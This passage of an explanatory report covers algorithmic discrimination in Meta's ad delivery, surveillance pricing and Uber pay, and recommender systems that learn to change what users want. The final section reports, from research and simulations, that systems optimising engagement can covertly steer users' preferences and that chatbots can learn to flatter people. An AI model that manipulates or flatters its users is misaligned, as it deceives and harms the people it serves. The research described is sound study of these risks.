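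The researchers ran pairs of identical real-world ads, one with the VRS and one without. The VRS reduced the variance but reached fewer people for the same money, so advertisers paid for the correction and users saw fewer opportunities. They then tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost advertisers less. Meta's version therefore costs more than it needs to, though fairer delivery may still cost something compared with no correction.

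An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance. Meta pays Guidehouse and supplies the data it uses. Those data include nothing about advertisers' costs, so the official reviews could not have found the problem that Imana and colleagues found. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

### What courts and regulators have decided

European equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group without good reason. Nobody has to intend the disadvantage, so the concept applies well to an algorithm that sorts people as a side effect.

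On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated in this way when showing job ads to Dutch users. The evidence came from Global Witness, a British campaign group that ran real job ads in several countries in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that 90.9 percent of the ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6 percent of those for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, says the Institute found that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and act to correct it.

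Berty Bannor, a lawyer at one of the complainant organisations, described the hearing in Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Meta acknowledged that the algorithm used data such as age, interests, location and gender, but argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

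France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to correct the problem. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

American cases must also overcome Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people post. Platforms can invoke it because advertisers write the ads. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, dated 24 July 2025, rejected this defence in the case about college ads. The judge reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta steering the ads towards Black users, not from anything the colleges had written. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, a California appeals court has also let a case proceed over insurance ads that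 allegedly went to men and younger people.

The Washington court allowed the case to continue without deciding whether Meta had discriminated. The judge called the plaintiff's claim an "archetypal allegation", at a stage when the court has to assume that the plaintiff's facts are true. Brody therefore overstates the order by writing that the court held the conduct to be "archetypal" discrimination.

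### When the majority dominates the score

Optimisation can also serve a group badly because the group is small. This is probably what the 2018 papers on optimisation systems meant by "majority dominance", and a simple calculation gives the idea. Suppose a model is right for 98 percent of a majority that makes up 95 percent of users, and for 60 percent of the remaining minority. Its overall accuracy is

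$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 96.1\%$$

which looks excellent. Among a million users, however, the model makes 19,000 mistakes about the majority and 20,000 about the minority. One user in twenty belongs to the minority, and the minority suffers more than half of the errors.

Testing can make this worse. If a new version raises accuracy for the majority by half a point and lowers it for the minority by five points, overall accuracy rises to 96.3 percent, so a provider that looks only at the total would launch the new version.

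"Minority erasure" could refer to the next step, in which badly served people leave. If half of the minority stopped using this service, overall accuracy would rise from 96.1 to 97.0 percent without any change to the model. The provider would also have less data about the minority users who remained, and less commercial reason to collect more.

Pokémon Go is the 2018 papers' main example of uneven coverage. The game places virtual creatures at real locations, and Overdorf and colleagues report that majority-Black neighbourhoods and rural areas got fewer of them. They attribute this to imbalanced map data. Much of that data came from Ingress, an earlier game by the same company, Niantic, whose players had suggested local landmarks. Places with few Ingress players therefore started with few landmarks.

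The rural gap is easy to explain because the countryside has fewer people and fewer landmarks to suggest. The gap in majority-Black city neighbourhoods is harder to explain that way. Niantic didn't need to use race as a category for this gap to appear, because its map reflected who had played before. Overdorf and colleagues add that Niantic tried to fix the imbalance by processing its data but found it difficult, since adjusting existing data cannot supply landmarks that nobody recorded.

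Missing out on a game is a smaller loss than missing out on a job. It is also less clearly caused by optimisation, because a printed guidebook by the same contributors would have had the same gaps. Optimisation would add to the problem if Niantic put new features where they led to the most play, since those places would tend to have players already.

### Is a skew just relevance?

Meta's defence, as Brody summarises it, is that people get the ads most relevant to them and any differences even out at scale. This is a good defence for some ads. Ali and colleagues targeted the same audience with ads for three lists of the year's best albums. The people who saw the ad for the general list were 45 percent white, compared with 80 percent for the country music list and 13 percent for the hip-hop list. If tastes differ this way, most people saw the list they would have preferred, and those who saw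 the wrong one lost very little.

The defence is weaker for the other results. The transparent pictures changed the audience although no viewer could see a difference, so that part of the skew can't have made the ads more relevant. Ali and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click. Relevance would have favoured women, and the skew probably arose because other advertisers were paying more to reach them.

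Even an accurate prediction about a group can be wrong about its members. In the worked example, the model correctly predicts that women click half as often as men, but 10,000 women still miss a job ad that would have interested them. Brody compares this with railway segregation. In 1950 the US Supreme Court held that low average demand among Black passengers was "no answer to the particular passenger" whom the railway had refused a seat. The point about averages applies to both cases, though the comparison is imperfect because a person who doesn't see an ad can still apply for the job.

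The differences do not necessarily even out either. A woman who misses the lumber ad may see one for a cashier's job instead, so men and women could receive equal numbers of job ads and still learn about different occupations and wages. If they then click on what they see, their clicks become evidence for the original predictions.

Treating groups differently is not always wrong. A 2026 presentation at ERA, the Academy of European Law, quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who says that discrimination in the general sense just means differentiating and is harmless, but that differentiating people because they belong to socially distinct groups is wrong in many cases. For ads, a reasonable test is what somebody loses by not seeing one, and whether the prediction depends on their own behaviour or on a stereotype about people like them. By that test, a skew in album lists is mostly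 harmless, while a skew in ads for jobs, housing, credit or education needs a justification.

Other users' preferences can also cause the problem. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected that its own matching algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the suspicion justified in 2023. Such a system can accurately predict whom users will choose and still give some people fewer chances to meet anyone.

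How much the skew in job ads harms people is still uncertain, because the audits measured who saw an ad, not who applied or got hired. Global Witness took its test ads from Indeed, a job site anyone can search, so people who weren't shown the ads on Facebook could still have found those jobs. The harm is probably greatest for people who weren't looking for work or wouldn't have thought to search for that kind of job.

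## Do services set prices and pay person by person, and who gains?

Online services sometimes charge people different prices for the same thing at the same moment, but there is little public evidence that they base those prices on personal data. The evidence on pay is stronger. Uber drivers in Britain who shared their records earned less per hour, on average, after the company introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023. Whether buyers and workers lose overall depends on how much a firm knows about them and how easily they can go elsewhere.

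### Three ways to vary a price

In dynamic pricing, a price changes with time and demand, but everyone who asks at the same moment gets the same price, as the retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). A well-known example is Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares in a neighbourhood when there are more ride requests than available drivers.

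A randomised price test is an A/B test of prices, so two shoppers may see different prices for the same eggs purely by chance.

In surveillance pricing, a seller uses personal data, such as location, browsing or past purchases, to set the price for one person or a group of similar people. Regulators often call it personalised pricing. Economists treat it as a kind of price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for reasons other than cost.

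A single receipt can't show whether a price came from dynamic pricing, a random test or surveillance pricing. Two people who pay different fares for the same ride may have asked a minute apart, been placed in different test groups, or had different profiles. An investigator needs many people to check the same price at the same time to rule out dynamic pricing. The next step is to check whether the remaining price differences correlate with anything about the people, which would distinguish surveillance pricing from a random test. Most public investigations complete only the first step.

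Random price tests can also lead to personal pricing. A seller that has only ever charged one price doesn't know how many customers it would lose at a higher one, so it may first test randomly assigned prices, then use the results to train a model that sets personal prices.

### Five buyers and one seller

In a simple example, five people want a product that costs nothing to make, such as a download. The most they would pay is $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 respectively. A buyer's surplus is the most they would pay minus the price they actually pay.

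| Pricing | Seller earns | Buyers' total surplus | People who go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $6 | $18 | $6 | 2 |
| Two groups, at $8 and $4 | $24 | $4 | 1 |
| A personal price for each buyer | $30 | $0 | 0 |

With one price, the seller earns the most by charging $6. Three people buy, which brings in $18, and their surpluses are $4, $2 and $0. A price of $8 or $4 would bring in only $16.

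Now suppose the seller has enough data to separate the two keenest buyers from the other three. It charges the keen pair $8 and everyone else $4. The keen buyers each pay $2 more than before, the person who values the product at $6 saves $2, and one more person can afford it. Buyers as a group are $2 worse off.

With perfect information, the seller charges each person the most they would pay. Everybody gets the product, including the person who would pay only $2, and the total value created rises from $24 to $30. Economists would call this outcome efficient, but the seller keeps all the value.

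More data can also help buyers. If the seller instead charged $6 to the top three and $2 to the bottom two, much as a cinema charges students less, it would earn $22. Nobody would go without, and the buyers' surplus would rise to $8, more than under a single price. But the same data also allow the $8 and $4 split, and a seller whose objective is revenue would choose that one because it earns $2 more.

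Competition limits all of this. If a rival sold the same product to everybody for $3, nobody would pay the first seller more than $3, however much it knew about them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, makes a similar point in its *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), saying that real sellers can't read their customers perfectly and that most face competitors. The statement also cites a 2024 paper by the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can.

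### What investigators have found

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight firms that sell pricing tools or advice, including McKinsey, Accenture and Revionics, to explain how their products used personal data. It released preliminary findings in January 2025. According to the summary in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026), grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help individualise online prices. The inputs included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in a virtual cart.

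These findings show that the tools exist and have customers, but not what anybody paid. In one hypothetical example from the FTC, software profiles a shopper as a new parent, who then sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. This personalises the ranking rather than the price, so the parent would spend more even if each thermometer cost the same for everyone.

Andrew Ferguson, who took over as chair of the FTC days after the release, had the study closed. The agency later said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" because it had questioned middlemen (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). That is harsh, but the study did leave a gap in the evidence on actual pricing decisions.

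The testing organisation Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published the most systematic public test, *Same Cart, Different Price*, in December 2025. In it, 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries, from the same shops and at the same time, on the delivery service Instacart. About three quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item was up to 23 percent above the lowest, and the totals for identical baskets differed by about 7 percent on average. At one Safeway in Washington, DC, a dozen eggs of one brand had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

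Because the volunteers shopped at the same time, changes in demand can't explain the differences. Instacart replied that the price differences came from short, randomised tests that it ran for retailers, and that it used no personal or demographic data to assign the prices. The differences fit that account. To refute it, the investigators would have had to show that the same kinds of people kept getting the higher prices. Instacart stopped the item price tests later that month.

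The investigators estimated that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That figure assumes the household keeps getting the higher prices. If Instacart set new random prices for each order, the differences would mostly cancel out. The lasting cost to shoppers probably comes after a random test, if the retailer learns that they tolerate $4.79 and then charges everyone that price.

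*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports several other cases, which are more suggestive than conclusive. A reporter in San Francisco changed a web browser's location and found that shoppers in Phoenix and the Midwest were offered lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors, who alleged that its prices depended on whether a customer was inside the shop or in the car park. Both of these cases involve location, which is personal data but much less than a detailed profile.

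New York City's council has cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company, who alleged that its app charged customers more when their phone batteries were low. This would be an especially predatory form of surveillance pricing, since somebody with a dying phone can't easily compare fares, but the allegation is one person's account. Advocates make similar accusations against the supermarket chain Kroger, which tracks its shoppers closely and uses digital price tags but denies that personal data affect its prices. Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that many of the companies under scrutiny have issued denials.

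Saunders doubts that the practice is widespread among mainstream retailers, but he sees it "cropping up more and more" because AI has made it easy to set up. In August 2026 the FTC described its extent as "not well understood". Shoppers can't easily find out, because each sees only the price they are offered.

### A field experiment with personal prices

The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested what happens when a firm personalises its prices. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) describes their experiments, which began in 2015 at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that normally charged employers $99 a month for a subscription.

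Prospective customers described their businesses when they registered. Dubé and Misra showed each of nearly 8,000 of them one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. They then trained a model on the descriptions and on who subscribed at which price, used it to predict each customer's sensitivity to price, and tested the resulting prices on new customers.

ZipRecruiter had been charging less than the most profitable price, so much of the extra profit did not depend on personalisation. The best single price would have raised expected profit by 55 percent. Personal prices raised it a further 19 percent from that higher level, for a total gain of 86 percent over the old price. Customers' total surplus fell compared with the best single price, but more than 60 percent of customers were better off, because they would pay less while a minority would pay much more.

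Defenders of personal pricing like the 60 percent figure, which counts customers who gained compared with a much higher single price that ZipRecruiter could have charged, not compared with the $99 it had been charging. A company that builds a pricing model is likely to discover at the same time that it can profit from a higher single price and from personal prices. The customers were also businesses, so the result is weak evidence about groceries or poor households.

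Dubé and Misra also simulated firms with different amounts of data and found that customers' surplus did not steadily rise or fall as the data became more detailed. In the five-buyer example too, some ways of grouping the buyers leave them with more surplus than a single price does, while a seller with perfect information leaves them with none. The FTC reads the limited research as showing that profits usually rise, some consumers gain while others lose, and consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

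### Do personal prices help poorer buyers?

The main argument for personal pricing is that it works like a progressive tax. Rich people can generally pay more, so a seller can charge them more and charge less to poorer people whom a single price would exclude. In the two-group example, a person who would pay only $4 can now buy the product. Discounts for students and pensioners have long worked this way, and few people object to them.

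This works when the people who would pay least are also the poorest. But pricing software estimates willingness to pay, which depends on need and alternatives as well as income. A rich shopper with a car and three supermarkets nearby may be very sensitive to price, while a poor shopper who can't leave the house may have to accept whatever the delivery app charges. In the example, the poor shopper would be the $10 buyer.

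Many of the hypothetical cases in the FTC's list of practices that would raise legal concerns if sellers hid them involve such people. A food delivery company charges more to customers who seem unable to go out, and a grocer charges more for milk because several children live at the address. A hotel charges more to a guest who seems to be travelling to a funeral. A retailer charges more for a home-security camera when court records identify the customer as a recent victim of crime. A model that maximised revenue could set prices in these ways unless its designers restricted it.

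A seller can also offer poor people lower prices without secret profiles. If a discount's conditions are public, customers can see whether they qualify and critics can check who benefits. Such discounts miss some people who need them, and a model with good income data might miss fewer. The argument for using profiles is therefore sound for a seller that sets out to reach poorer customers, but nobody has published good evidence that current pricing systems do so.

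Many people dislike individual prices, regardless of whether consumers gain or lose overall. A 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, cited by the FTC, found that consumers consider a price based on their personal information less fair than prices for broader segments of customers. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that shoppers lose a long-standing advantage, which is that "the consumer is essentially anonymous when the price is set".

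### Fares and pay at Uber

A company that buys labour can use the same method in reverse, by estimating the least that each worker would accept. Suppose five riders will each pay $12 for a trip, and five drivers would accept no less than $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10. If the company must pay every driver the same, its most profitable rate is $6, at which three drivers work and the company keeps $18. If it knows each driver's minimum and pays only that, all five work and the company keeps $30, but no driver earns anything above their minimum.

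Uber used to calculate a fare from time and distance, keep a fixed commission and pass the rest to the driver. It now quotes the rider a fare in advance and calculates the driver's offer separately. Uber keeps the difference, which can vary from trip to trip. Under the old system, a driver would always get £15 from a £20 fare with a 25 percent commission. Under separate pricing, the offer might be £16 or £11, and a driver deciding whether to take it has no fixed rate to check it against.

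Uber introduced dynamic pricing of this kind in Britain in 2023. To examine the effects, Binns, Stein and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). The drivers had used their data protection rights to get their records from Uber. Average hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation but before drivers' costs, fell from more than £22 to just over £19. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Drivers also spent more time waiting, and their pay became less predictable and more unequal.

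Uber replied that it did not recognise the figures. It said that drivers receive a weekly summary showing what they and the company each got from their trips.

The study benefits from using Uber's own records of each trip instead of drivers' recollections. But the drivers volunteered through a project that involved union organisers, so they may not be typical. There was also no control group, so the comparison before and after 2023 includes the effects of anything else that changed in those years, such as the number of drivers competing for work. Uber's larger share of fares can't explain the whole fall in hourly earnings, which was about 14 percent. At unchanged fares, a rise in that share from 25 to 29 percent would cut a driver's pay by about 5 percent. Longer waits probably account for part of the rest.

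The study also doesn't show that Uber set pay person by person. Pay can become more unequal because an algorithm profiles drivers, or because some drivers work in places and at times that the algorithm now rewards less. The FTC is looking into whether such profiling happens in the United States. Smalley reports that the FTC said in October 2026 that ride-hailing and delivery companies may be basing offers on drivers' phone usage and on the payments they accepted in the past.

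Earlier research on Uber was more favourable, but it was about riders. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) analysed almost 50 million requests for UberX, the company's standard service, in four American cities. Uber calculated surge multipliers precisely but rounded them before showing them, so riders in nearly identical conditions saw different prices. The researchers, one of whom worked for Uber, compared these riders to estimate how much more people would have paid than they did. They put this surplus at about $1.60 for every dollar spent, or $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015.

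That number measures what riders gained from having UberX at all. Juan Camilo Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (2025) estimates the effect of surge pricing alone, using a model built on data from Houston. Compared with uniform prices, surge pricing made riders better off by about 3.6 percent of gross revenue, mainly because it kept some cars free at busy times. Riders at every income level gained. Drivers lost about 1 percent of gross revenue, and those who worked long hours lost most.

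Castillo's result is a good defence of dynamic pricing, at least for riders, but not of surveillance pricing. A surge fare rations scarce cars and draws drivers to where they are needed, whereas charging one of two neighbours more for an identical ride at the same moment does neither. Saunders similarly argues that people put up with changing fares because seats and cars are limited, while shops have plenty of groceries.

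### What the law requires

American law on surveillance pricing is new and varies by state. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses outside insurance and finance to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data, according to InfoLawGroup's *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws*. Skadden's *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026) gives the wording: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Shoppers can't tell from the label whether they are paying more or less than other people.

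Three states went further in 2026. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the differences.

| State | Who or what the law covers | Rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | No use of personal data to charge more for untaxed food | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Ban, with exceptions; other businesses must disclose personalised increases | 1 February 2027 |
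| New Jersey | Groceries, including household and pet products | Ban on personalised prices, higher or lower, with exceptions | 1 August 2027 |

All three allow some discounts and loyalty schemes. The seller with five customers could set a list price of $10 and send four of them personal coupons worth $2, $4, $6 and $8, so that each pays exactly their maximum and nobody pays more than the list price. Maryland's law, which forbids only higher prices and exempts promotional offers, might well permit this. New Jersey's would make it harder, because a discount must have public conditions and apply uniformly to everyone who meets them.

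Enforcement also differs. In Maryland, only the attorney general's office can act, and it must first give a business 45 days to fix the problem. New Jersey lets customers sue for three times their losses, though FPF notes that nobody yet knows how a court would calculate those losses. A customer would presumably have to prove what the price would have been without the data.

None of these definitions clearly covers a purely random price test, because such a test needs no personal data. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Maryland's statute uses "dynamic pricing" for what other states call surveillance pricing. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* distinguishes a separate group of rules, in California and Connecticut, that are meant to prevent price-fixing through pricing tools that use competitors' data.

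On 12 November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. The bill exempts genuine discounts, such as loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, and the bill was awaiting his signature on 17 November. Seattle had enacted a similar ban in October. New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. The state ban does not restrict digital price tags, according to *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026).

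The federal government has focused on personalised prices that are hidden from customers. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which hiding a personalised price would probably be unfair or deceptive wherever customers reasonably expect to pay the same as everybody else. Sellers should disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and what types of data were used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright, and it takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personal price could still be unfair. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The policy would not bind the courts or the FTC itself.

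Congress could also override the states. In March 2026 the White House asked it to pre-empt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". DLA Piper cites this as one reason pending state proposals may not take effect.

On 28 October the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to hand over the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, where they employ gig workers, pay. This time the agency is asking the companies that set the prices. The orders are part of a study, and the FTC has not accused any of the nine of breaking the law. The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders to reply, so the first answers are due around mid-December 2026.

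## Can a system that learns from feedback change what its users want?

In simulations, a system that learns from feedback can change what its users want without being programmed to. If changing users' tastes raises the number that the system maximises, a good enough learner may discover how to do it. Evidence from live services is more limited. It shows that chatbots can learn to flatter people, which is a related but different problem.

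### What counts as manipulation

Advertisers, teachers and friends all try to change what people want, and much of this is harmless. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is hidden. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim knows it. Manipulation is hidden influence on how a person decides, and it usually exploits a weakness, such as insecurity or a tendency to follow the crowd.

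Their example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends parade martinis in front of this person, the temptation is open and giving in is still the person's own choice. If other friends secretly arrange for the person to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they have manipulated the person, even though an evening without drink is the better outcome.

One difficulty is that hardly any influence is fully visible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that requires graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. They say the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers. By this standard, they judge that Uber manipulated drivers by showing them maps that mixed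 current and predicted demand. They don't object in the same way to Uber lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is happening.

Susser and colleagues also require intent, which is hard to apply to software that learns its own methods. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its score in training. It has intent, in the paper's limited sense, if its behaviour looks like planning towards an objective rather than an accident. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the influence. Harm is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how people would have fared otherwise. Making organ donation the default, for instance, exploits people's inertia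 but may save lives.

A workable definition of manipulation by optimisation systems draws on both accounts. A system manipulates people if it systematically steers their beliefs, wants or choices because doing so improves its score, and if those people are unaware of the influence and would not endorse it if they understood it. No person has to intend the result, but this doesn't excuse the provider. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A firm that sets a target for engagement and never checks how its software reaches the target fits that description.

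### An incentive without an intention

Suppose a service shows each user one item per visit and aims to maximise clicks. Item A gets an average of 1 click per visit. Item B gets an average of 0.5 clicks on the first visit, but it changes the user's taste and gets an average of 2 on every visit afterwards.

| Item shown | Visit 1 | Each of visits 2 to 10 | Total over ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
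| A | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5 |

A system that plans only one visit ahead picks A every time and gets 10 clicks in total, while one that plans for all ten visits picks B and gets 18.5. The second system's code need not mention taste. What the system shows affects the user's taste, which affects the clicks it counts, and that is enough to create an incentive to change the user's taste.

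The system doesn't have to look very far ahead to pick B, either. If it gives each visit a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, it picks B when that fraction is above about a third.

Even a traditional recommender, which optimises only for the near term, may be less safe than it seems, because the staff who choose between versions may consider longer-term results. Suppose they test two such recommenders. Version 1 always shows the item most likely to get a click now, which is A. Version 2 does the same, except that it first shows every new user one unfamiliar item, which happens to be B. By the second visit, the user's taste has changed and B is now the item most likely to get a click, so version 2 keeps showing it.

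After one visit, version 1 leads by 1 click to 0.5, but after ten, version 2 leads by 18.5 to 10. Staff who judge by long-run clicks will launch version 2, and they might conclude that users enjoy variety. Changing users' tastes was neither the staff's aim nor the algorithm's objective.

Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining and tuning can push a service towards long-run manipulation in this way. They find this ironic because services originally moved to long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait. Measuring return visits would have exposed Bing's deliberately worse search results, but it would also favour item B.

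### Systems that shift their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection between versions has this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by getting better at predicting clicks or by making its audience easier to predict. The audience can become easier to predict because individual readers change or because the unpredictable ones leave.

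In one test, a software agent played a game against its own past behaviour. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next, much like showing item B. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated, and ordinary versions almost never did. They then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed.

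One simple algorithm did this even without selection between agents. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated the time before. The reward for that earlier choice arrives when the agent makes its current choice, so the algorithm can credit the wrong action.

The researchers also built a simple simulation of a news recommender. Selection between versions made it more accurate, but readers' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. Selection increased drift only when accuracy was above 60 percent, and weaker recommenders under selection caused less drift than those without it. A possible remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

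In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, every article at the top of the page increased the reader's interest in its topic. The experiment shows that if news feeds change readers' interests, choosing the best-performing version can exploit the effect, even when each version is short-sighted. It can't show whether news feeds do this, because the researchers built the effect into the simulation.

### Forecasting a change in taste before launch

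A provider could try to forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a neural network trained on the past choices of simulated users inferred each user's current preferences and predicted how they would change under a recommender that had not been launched.

The researchers judged a recommender by scoring its picks against three sets of preferences: those users had under that recommender, those they had at the start, and those they would have developed if they had seen random items. They called the preference changes in the last case "natural" shifts.

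| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving users' tastes towards one region of the possible range. Judged by users' original tastes, its picks had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

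Adding the other two measures to the objective kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a provider that earns money from engagement would probably not consider slight.

The forecasts were imperfect but useful. The network predicted a total of 8.91 across the three measures for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, whose true total was 6.33. This made the recommender look safer than it was, but the network still ranked it well below the penalised one.

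These numbers come from a simulation and are not estimates for any real service. The researchers gave the simulated users a tendency to adopt convenient preferences, made some preferences easier to serve than others, and chose a set-up in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to change what users want. Their method also assumes that the provider knows roughly how preferences translate into choices. It still worked when that assumption was somewhat wrong, but real people also change their minds because of things that happen outside the app.

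### Predicting people and steering them

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because a forecast of a clear road attracts drivers who then fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative, meaning that they influence the outcome they are about. They measure a model's error as

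$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ is its error on one case *Z*, and *D*(θ) is the population that results from using the model. PR, the "performative risk", is the average error over that population. Standard machine learning assumes that the population stays the same whatever the model predicts. Here θ appears twice, so there are two ways to reduce the error.

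Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate them by comparing a new model θ with the current model φ:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))\big]$$

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets is how much that error changes because the new model changes people, and making it negative is steering.

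Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which also works for film recommendations. Suppose a service tells viewers how likely they are to click on a film. If it forecasts 50 percent, 70 percent of them click, and the click rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50. If the service forecasts 70 percent, 74 percent click. It retrains on this result and forecasts 74 percent, so 74.8 percent click. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75 percent, which is exactly the share of viewers who then click.

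The forecast with the lowest error is 83.3 percent. Only 76.7 percent of viewers then click, so the forecast is almost 7 percentage points too high. The average squared error still falls slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the viewers have become more uniform and so easier to predict. The same forecast would have had an error of 0.1944 on the old population, so the improvement comes entirely from changing the viewers.

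Ordinary retraining would stop at 75 percent, because new data would keep matching that forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable". They proved that retraining settles if people respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the error function has a suitable shape. They also proved that it may never settle if either condition fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more cases.

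*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. If part of what a model predicts does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a film, suitably restrained retraining converges towards that part, even when the model's influence is strong. So a feedback loop doesn't have to drift away from what people would have liked without the model.

But a stable model can still be harmful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a model has helped to produce never contradict it. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, whatever came before. It therefore can't fully describe item B, whose effect lasts after the first visit, although researchers have since extended the theory to such cases.

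### Chatbots trained on thumbs-ups

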